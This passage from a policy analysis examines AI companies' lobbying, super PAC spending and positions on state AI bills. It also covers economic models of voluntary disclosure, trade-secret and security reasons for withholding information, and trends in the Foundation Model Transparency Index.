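California's latest proposals are a harder test of companies' motives. Hashim and colleagues reported in November that they include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A company that wants mild rules would try to remove both. A company that wants rules to keep out competitors would accept them but resist exemptions for smaller developers. A public-spirited company might still object to the details, but it should propose alternatives that are about as strong and take the same position with legislators in private as it does in public. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many AI companies are much less supportive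 of regulation in private.

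## What lobbying and election spending show about company aims

AI companies disagree about regulation. Andreessen Horowitz has fought state safety bills since SB 1047, Anthropic has backed several of them, and OpenAI has moved from opposition to support. They have more in common on other subjects. For example, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) report in *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, that OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hired lobbyists to press the White House about data centres in 2025.

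### Positions on six measures

The companies have disagreed most sharply over liability and federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In spring 2026, Illinois considered SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from lawsuits over catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order that tried to curb those laws without Congress.

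The table gives the clearest public positions. A company missing from a row did not necessarily stay silent.

| Measure | Supported | Opposed | Sought changes or took no position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk of xAI | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic sought amendments, then gave cautious support; Google raised concerns | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic; OpenAI after the signing | CalChamber | OpenAI wanted other agreements to count as compliance | Law |
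| New York RAISE Act (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic after the signing | Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI wanted it to match SB 53; Anthropic took no formal position before it passed | Law, with amendments |
| Illinois SB 3444, liability shield (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic | | Not enacted |
| Illinois SB 315, yearly audits (2026) | OpenAI | | | Law |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, unless a strong federal standard replaces them | | No statute; executive order in December 2025 |

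OpenAI's two positions in Illinois are compatible, and the cost view predicts both. A company can accept a yearly check on its procedures and still want protection from lawsuits, which could cost it far more than an auditor would. Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield is harder to explain by self-interest, because the shield would have protected Anthropic too. But opposing an unpopular bill also brings good publicity, and Anthropic gave up little by doing so if the bill was likely to fail anyway.

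Support for pre-emption is ambiguous evidence of a company's aims, because a company can want one national law for good reasons. But a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal standard would have left frontier developers with almost no binding safety rules in the United States, so support for that ban is much better evidence of opposition to regulation than support for a strict national law would be.

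### What the lobbying figures include

American companies must report every quarter how much they spent on federal lobbying and which subjects they raised, but not how much they spent on each subject. A technology company's total therefore includes lobbying on taxes, government contracts and competition law as well as AI.

Several groups compile these reports. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) gives a 2025 total for 11 large technology companies. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (Issue One, 2026) covers a similar group and its trade associations in early 2026. The Financial Times added up individual companies' figures for the first half of the year, which the Norwegian site Digi.no reports in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. For the third quarter, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's spending,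 and *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) gives a combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia.

| Who spent it | Period | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 11 large technology companies | 2025 | More than $105m |
| 11 technology, social media and AI companies, with trade associations | January–March 2026 | $20m |
| Google | January–June 2026 | About $6.5m |
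| Microsoft | January–June 2026 | About $5m |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $3.53m |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | $2.22m |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9m |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | July–September 2026 | About $7.5m |

OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI while asking for stricter rules, so the size of a company's lobbying budget doesn't show whether it supports or opposes regulation. An advocate quoted by POGO is therefore wrong to say that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

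Estimates of lobbying spending don't always agree. POGO's figures imply that Nvidia spent about $2.9 million in the second quarter, nearly as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) put those two companies' spending at $3.17 million for that quarter and reported that Anthropic alone had outspent Nvidia. Perhaps only one of the estimates includes the fees of outside lobbying firms.

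Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts spending on AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. That is more than the 11 large companies together reported spending on lobbying on all subjects, so it must include many other organisations.

Tanglis and O'Grady of Public Citizen searched House lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and found that 3,570 lobbyists had reported at least one of these subjects in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. About 90% of the 3,570 had mentioned AI specifically.

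A lobbyist who raised AI once in a year of work on hospital funding counts as much as one who worked only on AI. The search also misses anyone who described work on data centres as "energy infrastructure". Tanglis and O'Grady found 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client, 82% of them for companies or corporate trade groups. Software and services firms accounted for only 30% of those corporate pairings. Retailers, hospitals, drug companies and film streaming services also lobby on AI, often as its customers.

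In 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 31 organisations with at least 28 lobbyists. The companies that the frontier laws mainly target therefore accounted for a small part of the AI lobbying in Washington.

Europe's best-known figure is even broader, covering all of the digital industry's EU lobbying, including on privacy and competition law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up what 733 digital companies and associations had declared in the EU's lobbying register, where companies estimate their own spending. The total was €151 million a year in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. It shows how much the industry cares about EU policy in general, but doesn't separate out spending on the AI Act.

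AI companies spend little on politics compared with what regulation could cost them. In the invented example of the safety test, a company could rationally spend $145 million to defeat a single rule, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million on all its federal lobbying in six months. In the 1970s, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why spending on American politics was so small relative to what was at stake. Money may buy less influence than critics fear, or a few million dollars may be enough for a company to get its arguments heard.

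### What companies tell federal agencies

Lobbying reports list the subject of a meeting but not what anyone said. Public comments are more informative because they show what a company told an agency and what evidence it cited.

Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 40 federal dockets, the public files that agencies keep on a proposed rule or request for information. They chose dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. After removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns from the 13,698 comments submitted, they had 2,664 left. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other group.

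A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. Tran and colleagues compared commenters after adjusting for the length of their comments:

| Commenter | All citations, relative to a business | Research articles, relative to a business |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
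| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that firms describe their own experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. About half of business comments cited the business's own work. Tran and colleagues had expected this share to be higher than in other groups, but found no reliable difference. Of the 38 organisations that produced 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

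Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture. This seems right for the version in which companies overwhelm an agency with research papers, but the comments are weaker evidence about other versions. A company's most valuable information is often what nobody else has, such as test results from an unreleased model, and it can describe those results without citing anything. The researchers also excluded extra attachments, where a company might put a technical report, and their "business" category includes many firms that only use AI.

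For the same reason, the study doesn't show that companies care little about evidence. Tran and colleagues see a conflict between how little companies cite and the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". They think these calls may be a delaying tactic. Citing so little is at least awkward for a company that tells a legislature to wait for better science. But a short comment from an engineer who ran the tests could be more useful to an agency than a long bibliography.

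### Who paid for the election groups

Companies' aims are easier to see in elections, where donors have to choose between candidates. Most of the AI money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with the candidates they help.

Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, followed within months. Both have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

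News reports often treat the first network as OpenAI's and the second as Anthropic's. The donations are more complicated:

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz | $25m each | Leading the Future | Investors' own |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | $25m | Leading the Future | An executive's own |
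| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | Leading the Future | The company's |
| Anthropic | $40m | Public First Action | The company's, not for candidates' elections |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | $1m | Public First's super PACs | An executive's own |
| Meta | $65m | Its own super PACs | The company's |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the figures for Andreessen and Horowitz, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives Amodei's. The figures for the Brockmans and Perplexity come from CIO Insider, and Meta's come from Moore. Meta, which directed its money to state races, is therefore the clearest case of an AI developer using company funds to elect candidates.

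OpenAI still had close ties to Leading the Future. Its president, Brockman, was a leading donor. Its chief lobbyist, Lehane, helped found the network, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). An outsider could fairly conclude that the campaign reflected the company's wishes. But many of OpenAI's staff objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million. Some staff gave money to the other side.

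Anthropic gave its money in two equal gifts, in February and July 2026, to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the rival network. Anthropic (2026) states that the group may use both gifts only for public education and policy work. The restriction matters less than it appears to, because the network can ask other donors to pay for its campaigns if Anthropic pays for its policy work.

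Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that total by then. The group doesn't publish its donors' names, but an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports that donors include employees of OpenAI and Google.

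Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political money from AI developers, executives and investors, and describes it as an effort to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies. The total is a fair measure of the industry's political spending but a poor measure of its spending against regulation, because some of these donors were paying to defeat each other's candidates.

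### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. By February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Stan reports that by the June primary, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on congressional primaries.

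Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had removed an opponent but gained nothing on policy from Lasher's win.

The network's choice of target is the best evidence of its aims. The network spent more than $8 million to stop a candidate known for one AI law, though a Democrat would almost certainly win the seat whoever won the primary. A donor who only wanted sensible national rules could have spent the money better. The network probably wanted to warn other legislators, as the cryptocurrency industry did in 2024. Moore reported that, as of February, most of the network's advertisements didn't mention AI, which suggests that its strategists didn't expect its views on AI to win votes.

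### A weak autumn for Leading the Future

The network then reported no new donations between July and September. A spokesman for Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and early donor, said Conway regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin calculated in mid-October that the network had spent $28.4 million and had just over $20 million left.

Those two sums make up less than half of the $125 million that Leading the Future said it had raised by the end of 2025. Running costs and state races may explain some of the difference. But the $125 million included tens of millions in pledges, some of which may never have been paid. A political fund's announced size can frighten legislators even if the money doesn't arrive, so it is a bad guide to what donors paid.

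The network also became more cautious about where it spent. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

Its largest spending on a competitive race in November supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the amount at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Over the whole election, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported that they had already spent $55.5 million by mid-August, so most of the money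 went to primaries.

Public First had mixed results too. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost, but in Alabama it spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in the primary who then lost in November. Most Republicans in close races lost, whichever AI network had supported them. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to anger over data centres. A general swing towards Democrats would explain most of these defeats even if AI safety had no effect on how people voted.

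Before the vote, Hashim and Irwin argued that voters want regulation so strongly that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that". The results are consistent with this view but are only weak evidence for it, because the network opposing regulation spent so little where it could have changed the outcome.

### Why spending does not show influence

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows why the win rates that political groups like to quote are misleading, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, but about half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates. Because Fairshake mostly backed likely winners, most of its victories would have happened without its money.

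Political spending can also have effects that don't show up in election results. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill, and nobody outside the office would know. A candidate who wins without a group's help may still want to keep its support. So the November defeats don't prove that the spending was useless, but these other effects are hard to check. Since the campaign against Bores began, Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly audits, which a frightened legislature would be unlikely to do.

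It is also hard to tell what lobbying achieved. AI lobbying grew every year from 2023 to 2025, and Congress passed no general AI law. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge "effectively throttled" federal regulation. But Congress also refused to pre-empt state laws, although pre-emption was what much of the industry wanted most. Congress passes few major laws on any subject, and its inaction here spared companies a general federal AI law but left them subject to state laws.

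Even a regulator's written reply to a comment is weak evidence that the comment changed the rule. Research by Alexander Love, which Tran and colleagues cite, examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often mention well-funded commenters so that rejecting their requests will stand up in court.

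Influence is easier to trace when a company asked for a specific change and the text then changed. The closest example is New York's RAISE Act, whose amended version largely matches California's law, as OpenAI had reportedly urged. But Governor Hochul had her own reasons to copy a law that was already in force, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter warns that a rule can match an industry's wishes even when the industry has not captured the officials behind it. Researchers would need the drafts and correspondence from the governor's office to establish whether OpenAI influenced the amendments.

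## Reasons for withholding information and how far they hold

In theory, companies shouldn't need a law to make them disclose how good their products are. A company with good news will publish it, and buyers will think badly of a company that says nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller writes "at least six" on the label, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. So the seller does best to write the true number, even if nobody else sells apples. The economist Paul Milgrom reached the same result in the same year.

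### Five products and a cost of disclosure

Suppose five companies sell products worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to buyers. Each company can prove its product's quality for free, and buyers pay a company that stays silent the average value of all the silent companies' products.

If nobody discloses, every company gets 60, so the companies with products worth 100 and 80 disclose. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the company at 60 discloses too. The average of the last two is 30, so the company at 40 discloses. The last company gets 20 whether or not it discloses, because buyers have already worked out its quality.

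Now suppose that disclosure costs 25.

| Silent companies | What a silent company gets | What the best of them would get by disclosing | Does it disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | 75 | Yes |
| 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50 | 55 | Yes |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 35 | No |

Only the top two companies disclose. Buyers can't distinguish the other three, so they pay 40 for each product, even the one worth 20. If buyers already expected the company at 60 to disclose, they would pay only 30 to a company that stayed silent, and the company at 60 would do better to disclose and keep 35 after the cost. Companies in an industry where disclosure is routine may therefore keep disclosing at a cost that would have stopped them from starting.

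*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) concluded that when disclosure is costly, companies disclose more than is good for society, and that its analysis offered no support for making disclosure mandatory. In the example, the top two companies spend 50 between them on disclosure, and buyers still get the same five products. But Jovanovic warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

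These models fit AI badly. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that the result holds only if anti-fraud laws are strong enough to keep sellers truthful, but outsiders often can't check what an AI company says. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. A developer that says nothing about a danger may have found it or may never have looked, so a company with bad news can pass for one that has no information. A law that makes companies publish their test results but doesn't make them test could even reward them for not looking.

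The biggest problem is probably that customers gain little from safety measures that protect other people, such as a model's refusal to help a terrorist, so a developer can stay silent about them without losing many sales.

The 25 stands for several real burdens of disclosure. Staff must prepare and check the documents, rivals may copy what they read, attackers may use it, and plaintiffs, journalists and legislators may act on it. Trade secrets probably matter most to the best companies, so withholding information to protect them isn't necessarily a bad sign, but lawsuits and embarrassment do the most harm to the companies with the most to hide.

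### Public and confidential disclosure

A company can publish information or give it in confidence to a regulator, an auditor or a court. Under SB 53, companies publish their safety frameworks on their websites but send summaries of the risks from internal use only to the state. Many objections to publication don't apply to confidential reports.

| Reason for withholding | What it covers | What it doesn't cover | Would confidential disclosure meet it? |
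|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Data sources, training methods, model design | Incidents, and safety test results for released models | Mostly |
| Security and misuse | Model weights, working attacks, dangerous instructions | The existence and size of a danger, and what the company did about it | Mostly, though every extra copy could leak |
| Lawsuits | Use of copyrighted or personal data, internal warnings about risk | Facts that support no legal claim | Only with legal limits on how others may use the information |
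| Embarrassment or unwanted regulation | Anything unflattering | Nothing that the public or a regulator has good reason to know | It avoids bad headlines but not regulation |

### Trade secrets

California's AB 2013 has brought the trade-secret argument to court. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources and size of the datasets, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

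Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law. The company argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that its data sources, dataset sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others don't know it and that the owner takes steps to protect. xAI said that a rival that learned about a source it had missed would immediately try to acquire it, and that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about these details.

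This is plausible for some details. If a developer discovers that an obscure legal archive makes its model much better at law, naming the archive reveals the discovery. But a company has to show that it has such a secret. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI never alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal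 their training data?* (2026).

Confidential disclosure would answer most of xAI's objection. The company itself cites court orders, including one in a case against OpenAI, that let the other side in a lawsuit examine AI training data but bar it from passing the data on. Secrets could still leak, because an auditor may also work for a rival and officials sometimes leave for jobs in the industry.

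The argument is much weaker for safety tests. A test result shows what a model does, which reveals little about how the developer built it, and rivals can test a released model themselves. xAI's point that consumers care about performance is, if anything, a reason to publish such results, and xAI says in its motion that it already publishes tests for political bias. But results for unreleased models can show rivals how far ahead a company is, which is why the developers in Ding's model sometimes withhold a warning.

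### Security and misuse

Publishing some safety information could cause the harm it describes. Suppose a company's biologists test whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and find that it reliably corrects a mistake that causes most amateurs to fail. Their report contains the prompts, the model's answers and an explanation of the mistake. Publishing it in full would help the people the company wants to stop, even if the company never released the model.

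The company could still publish that the model had crossed its threshold for biological risk, how many experts took part, how much more the model helped than a web search did, and how often the new safeguards failed. Government biosecurity specialists could read the rest and check whether the published summary was fair. Security therefore justifies withholding only a few pages of the report, and a company that cites it to withhold the whole document is probably claiming too much.

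Secrecy can also keep tests useful. If a company publishes all its test questions, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. A regulator could hold the questions instead, or the company could publish old ones as it replaces them.

Other information needs to stay secret only until someone fixes a problem. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish the details once a repair is available. A developer could likewise wait to publish a trick that gets past its model's safeguards until it has a fix. In the meantime, however, people who could defend themselves against an attack don't know to do so.

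Legislators already accept that some secrecy is reasonable. AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defence by federal bodies. SB 53 also allows redactions for security, but a company's written justification for them provides little assurance unless someone with access to the original can check it.

Reporting to a regulator confidentially resolves most of the security concern about sharing information, but not all of it. For example, a regulator does not need its own copy of a model's weights to learn how well a company protects them, and an extra copy would give thieves another target.

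### Lawsuits over training data

Developers have trained their models on enormous amounts of text and images from the internet, much of it under copyright. Authors and artists would know whom to sue if developers published a detailed list of sources.

Nobody knows how much these claims are worth. One federal judge held that Meta's training on books without the authors' consent was fair use, but the authors asked for permission to appeal because other judges had ruled differently, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In October, a federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research start-up but stressed that the case didn't involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. If courts decide that training without consent is lawful, much of this reason for secrecy will disappear.

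Until then, breaking a disclosure rule may be cheaper than obeying it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that a developer may rationally choose not to comply if the penalty is smaller than the copyright or privacy liability that an honest disclosure would expose. They contrast AB 2013 with the EU AI Act, which also requires summaries of training data:

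| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $2,500 per violation, under a general law on unfair competition |
| Enforcer | European Commission | No agency named; probably the attorney general |
| Format | Official template | Developer's choice |
| Private lawsuits | The Act creates no right to sue | For an injunction or restitution only |

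A private plaintiff in California must also show that the missing disclosure caused a loss, so an author can't rely on the fact that the developer used her book.

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest summary would raise a developer's chance of losing a $1 billion copyright case by 5 percentage points, for an expected cost of $50 million. If the state has a 50% chance of catching a developer that breaks the rule, the fine must exceed $100 million to make honesty cheaper. A $2,500 fine for one violation is far too small. The EU's 3% fine would be large enough only for a company with a turnover above about $3.3 billion.

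The gap between the two laws may be narrower than it looks, depending on how a Californian court would count violations. If it treated each of 100,000 users as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. Popular AI also reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law.

Large developers haven't openly defied AB 2013. Even xAI posted a summary the day after it sued, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted summaries too. Google acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the summaries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. By posting a vague summary, a developer gets most of the benefit of breaking the law with much less risk.

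The legislature made it easier for developers to be vague. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and unclear definitions, a committee changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". The Senate later let developers give a range instead of an exact number of data points. Industry influence is fairly easy to trace here, because the legislature removed much of the detail that opponents had objected to.

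Confidential disclosure only partly addresses the fear of lawsuits. The regulator itself may sue, or a court may order it to hand over the information. Courts can also get information directly from a developer, though this may be difficult. In September, a federal judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that Meta had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

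A legislature could limit how plaintiffs use what a company reports. American law, for example, keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Similar protection might encourage AI companies to assess catastrophic risk more frankly in writing, since an engineer's warning could otherwise become the main evidence against the company. This protection is harder to justify for disclosures about training data, because it would mostly shield companies from people they may have wronged.

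### What training-data summaries can achieve

Shen and colleagues also doubt that full compliance with these laws would achieve much. Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a model trained on her drawing. She might learn from AB 2013 disclosures which dataset to look into and when the developer collected it, but not whether it contains her drawing. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a law's purpose and its requirements a "specification gap". They argue that the illustrator would need a way to query the dataset, which neither California nor the EU requires developers to provide.

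They also describe an "enforcement gap", because regulators can't easily tell whether a summary is true. Nobody can find out how many documents a finished model trained on, or whether people consented, by testing it. Tests for particular passages can also mislead, because a model may have memorised a passage without ever repeating it, and researchers have shown that models can reproduce, word for word, passages that weren't in their training data.

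Food labels, which supporters of AI transparency often use as an example, have had the same problem. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped such checks. Shoppers can't easily check vitamin content themselves, whereas the buyer in Grossman's example can check the label by counting the apples.

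Finally, Shen and colleagues identify an "impact gap" between publishing information and changing what companies do. For example, customers who dislike a developer's data practices can't easily go elsewhere if every good model was trained on much the same internet data. Shen and colleagues recommend that each disclosure rule have a clear goal, a standard format, a named enforcer with enough money, and penalties proportionate to the violation.

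The summaries still have some value. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers supporting California in the appeal argue that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", in which a model has already been trained on the test questions. A vague summary will seldom prove that any of these are present, but it can give journalists and researchers a place to start looking.

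### Embarrassment and unwanted regulation

Companies don't cite embarrassment as a reason for secrecy, so the evidence that it motivates them is mostly indirect. It could lead them to hide failed tests, security breaches, near misses and broken promises, all of which may also prompt legislators to propose new rules. Disclosure laws most need to reveal these facts, so legislatures have little reason to protect companies from embarrassment.

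Companies do have one fair complaint. A developer that tests thoroughly will find more problems than one that barely tests, so if both publish what they find, the careful developer looks worse. The remedy is to require similar tests of every developer, so that their results can be compared.

A confidential report would spare a company bad publicity, but it wouldn't help a company that fears regulation, because the regulator would read it. People whom the company can't silence are better sources of information that might prompt regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators legal safe harbours and requiring companies to publish information.

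### What confidential disclosure cannot replace

American courts may find it easier to uphold confidential reporting than compulsory publication. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a law that makes companies speak directly to the public. Under a 2025 appeals court ruling, such laws generally face the strictest constitutional test unless they concern commercial speech. Bernal applied a milder test because he thought AB 2013 probably did concern commercial speech, since it helps people choose between products. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that if courts accepted xAI's arguments, the disclosure duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would also be in question.

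But a regulator can't do everything that the public can. Shen and colleagues note that government agencies employ few AI experts, so outside researchers may spot errors that officials miss. A regulator that is too close to the industry may also withhold bad news. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, adds that people need this information to make decisions as citizens as well as consumers.

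Confidential reports also don't inform buyers, who will go on paying silent companies the average. An auditor could partly solve this by reading everything and publishing only a verdict. In the five-product example, an auditor could certify that a product was worth "at least 60" without revealing how the company made it. Buyers would wonder why the certificate didn't say "at least 80", so each company would want the highest certificate it could honestly get. Illinois's yearly audits come closest to this, but the auditors don't have to judge whether a model is safe.

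## How much companies disclose, and to whom

AI developers tell the public a fair amount about how people may use their models but much less about how the models are built. The most detailed record of what they disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that companies can adapt for many products.

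*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the company's flagship model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Thirty cover the model itself, including tests of its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. A company earns the point by publishing a clear answer, even an unflattering one.

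The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report on themselves. Seven did, and the researchers searched public documents to score six others. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then dispute its score or publish more information, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

### Whether companies have become more secretive

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. These averages exaggerate both the rise and the fall.

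The researchers used the same indicators in 2023 and 2024, but in 2023 they looked only for information that was already public. In 2024, they asked companies to fill in reports, and companies released new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. Much of the rise between the two years therefore came from asking companies for information.

In 2025, the researchers replaced 55 indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. Many of the altered indicators are stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The companies assessed also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22 points, while the five developers that dropped out had averaged 63 the year before.

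The nine companies scored in both years give a better comparison:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Wrote its own report in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
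| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |

Their average fell from 55 to 49, about a third of the headline drop. The falls of two to nine points could easily come from the stricter indicators. Mistral fell 37 points partly because it stopped submitting a report and the researchers scored a closed model instead of an open one. The declines at Meta and OpenAI are harder to attribute to such changes, since both companies wrote their own reports in both years. Among the six companies in all three editions, these two ranked first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two by 2025.

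Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also provides some direct evidence of companies withdrawing information. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report to the index also fell from 74% to 30%.

So disclosure probably declined in 2025, but by much less than 17 points and mostly at a few companies. The scores predate SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, so they can't show whether that law has changed anything.

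### What the scores suggest about motives

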